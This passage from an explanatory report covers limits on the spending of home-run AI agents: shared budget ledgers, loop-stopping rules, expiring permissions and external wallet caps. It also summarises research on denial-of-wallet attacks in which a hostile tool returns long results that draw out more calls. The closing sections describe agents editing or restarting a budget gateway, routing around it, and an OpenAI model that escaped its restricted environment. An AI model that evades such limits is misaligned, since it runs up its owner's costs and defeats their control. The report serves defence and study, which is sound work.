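Microsoft made a related mistake while developing TokenOps. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate processes, each with its own counter, so together they could spend $4 on a $2 budget. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to one shared ledger. On a home machine, the gateway in front of the model is a natural place for that ledger, because every agent's calls pass through it.

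### Rules that stop a run early

A budget stops a run only after the agent has used it up, but other rules can act earlier. TokenOps checks whether the same action keeps producing the same result. If so, it adds a correction to the prompt. If the repetition continues, it halts the run and refuses all further calls until a person resumes the run.

In 27 trials with the agent programs browser-use and MetaGPT, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. With it, 26 runs finished within their budget, up from 18. Microsoft was testing its own system, and the results don't show whether the answers were correct.

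In *Persistent Billable State* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues developed rules against denial-of-wallet attacks, which are attempts to run up someone else's bill. The attacker controls a tool that the agent uses and makes it return long, plausible results that encourage more tool calls. The victim pays for those results again each time the harness resends the history. The table lists the researchers' moderate settings and how each rule would affect the example loop on a local model.

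| What the rule measures | Threshold | Effect on the local example loop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per call or 50,000 per session | Refuses the first call |
| Prompt growth from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if that is over 2,000 | Never triggers |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn or 15 calls in total | Stops it at the sixth turn, if every turn uses a tool |
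| Cost | $0.10 | Never triggers at a price of zero |

The rules stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. The growth rule triggered first in 40 of them, but it would never stop the example loop because the loop's prompt stays the same size. The size rule would stop the loop immediately, but it would also block a useful agent with an equally long history. The more relaxed settings allow 100,000 tokens per call. An agent that wakes for a heartbeat and uses no tools could also avoid the tool rule, and if each heartbeat opened a new session, the session counts would restart.

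The rules differed widely in how often they stopped harmless runs. The growth rule interrupted only 2 of 1,050. The limit of five tool turns in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps. When Zhang and colleagues applied that limit only to runs whose prompts were growing, it interrupted none of the 60, but the cost rule still stopped seven.

They then tried a budget that increases with progress. An agent started with a limit of 10 cents, which rose to 13 and then 16 cents only after separate software verified that the agent had reached a milestone. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks under this policy and 13 under a fixed 10-cent limit. The comparison used only one model, and some of the benefit came from having more money to spend. An owner could apply the same idea to tokens, but an assistant told to find something useful to do has no obvious milestones.

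*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of budgets that refill. A trusted program divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each a single token budget. The agent can change its plan or retry within a subtask, but it gets no more tokens for doing so. Before the agent can start a subtask that depends on an earlier one, the program checks independent records, such as the status of an order, to confirm that the earlier one is complete. If a fault interrupts a subtask, the agent can continue only with tokens from a shared recovery reserve that never resets. The paper reports that this design limited token use under attack and still let agents complete ordinary tasks.

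Both papers deal with attackers, so their results don't show how well the defences would stop accidental loops. An accidental loop isn't designed to stay below a threshold, which should make it easier to stop. But the attacks mostly relied on growing prompts or misleading tool results, and an agent can repeat itself uselessly without either. The papers also assume that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter the software that enforces the limits, which is often untrue for an assistant with full access to its owner's computer.

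### Permission that expires

An owner can also set the gateway to refuse an agent after a fixed period unless a person renews its permission. Parts of this idea appear in the literature. Khan sketches a system in which agents on several machines hold temporary, revocable permissions to spend from a shared budget, and Ye and Tan's contracts expire after a set time. Neither paper tests renewal by a person.

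Permission that expires limits how long an unnoticed agent can run (T in the harm formula) instead of capping its cost. If permission lasts one day and the owner is away for a week, the example loop can take at most 1,440 steps after the last renewal instead of 10,080. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong at any time during the day, it takes 720 useless steps on average before permission expires.

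Unlike a spend alert, an expiring permission stops the agent if nobody responds. It also stops useful agents, so owners may choose long expiry periods or get into the habit of renewing without looking. Renewal has to require something the agent can't supply, such as a code on the owner's phone. The permission doesn't limit how many calls agents make before it expires, so a fleet of multiplying agents could still do a lot in a day unless the owner also caps calls.

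### Limits that other services set

An owner can also set limits with the outside services that a local agent uses, where the agent can't change them. For example, a service called ATXP pays for an agent's requests from a wallet and returns HTTP 402 ("payment required") once the wallet is empty. An owner who puts $10 in such a wallet sets a fixed limit on what the agent can spend through it, although Khan points out that this can't prevent overspending within a request already in progress.

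Amazon's cloud service offers budgets that automatically revoke access when an account reaches a threshold. Such a budget might have cut the DN42 scan short, depending on how quickly Amazon registered the charges. On a code host, the owner can give the agent a separate account with access to only one project, so a runaway agent can't damage the others.

### Who switches it on, and who can switch it off

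There seems to be no published count of how many agent tools come with a budget switched on. Ye and Tan's comparison of eight major agent frameworks doesn't cover default settings, but it found that all eight offer a maximum number of iterations and a timeout, and seven fully support token limits. The 68 unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues found show that some developers leave these limits out.

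Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of software for MCP, a standard for connecting tools to agents. Only 71 (1.9 percent) showed any sign of a safeguard against excessive use, and none covered all four of the researchers' rules. This is weak evidence about agents, because the repositories contain tools and connections, while the safeguards belong mainly in the harness.

Owners who need a local limit usually have not foreseen that their agent could get caught in a loop, so they have little reason to set one up. Hugging Face's guide to running OpenClaw locally does not include a step for setting a limit. The makers of harnesses and local model servers could remove much of this problem by shipping their software with a cap that the owner has to raise, as model providers do with their tier limits.

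The owner also has to keep the agent from changing or bypassing an installed limit. An agent that can run commands as its owner may be able to edit the gateway's settings, restart it to clear the count, or send requests straight to the model server. Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving only the gateway the credentials for the model. At home, an owner could run the gateway and the server under another user account or on a second computer, and set the server to accept requests only from the gateway.

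This precaution matters even if nobody means any harm. The OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment was only trying to publish its results as instructed. An agent that receives the message "budget exceeded" might likewise treat it as an obstacle to get around. Some harnesses might get around the limit without any decision by the model. OpenClaw, for example, can switch to the next model on its fallback list after a refusal. If that model is hosted, the runaway continues and starts to cost money. To prevent this, the owner has to route every model through the same gateway or remove the fallbacks.

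An owner who does all this can have better protection than a provider's spending cap, because a local control can count actions directly. In one experiment, Ye and Tan limited a research agent to six web searches, regardless of how many tokens it used. An owner could similarly allow ten emails a day or require approval before the agent deletes a file. The limit has to be in the tool that carries out the action, and the agent must have no other way to do the same thing. The limit then also covers scripts the agent leaves running. A local control can also stop the agent at a safe point, for example by letting it finish renaming a function in all 40 files before refusing its next call.
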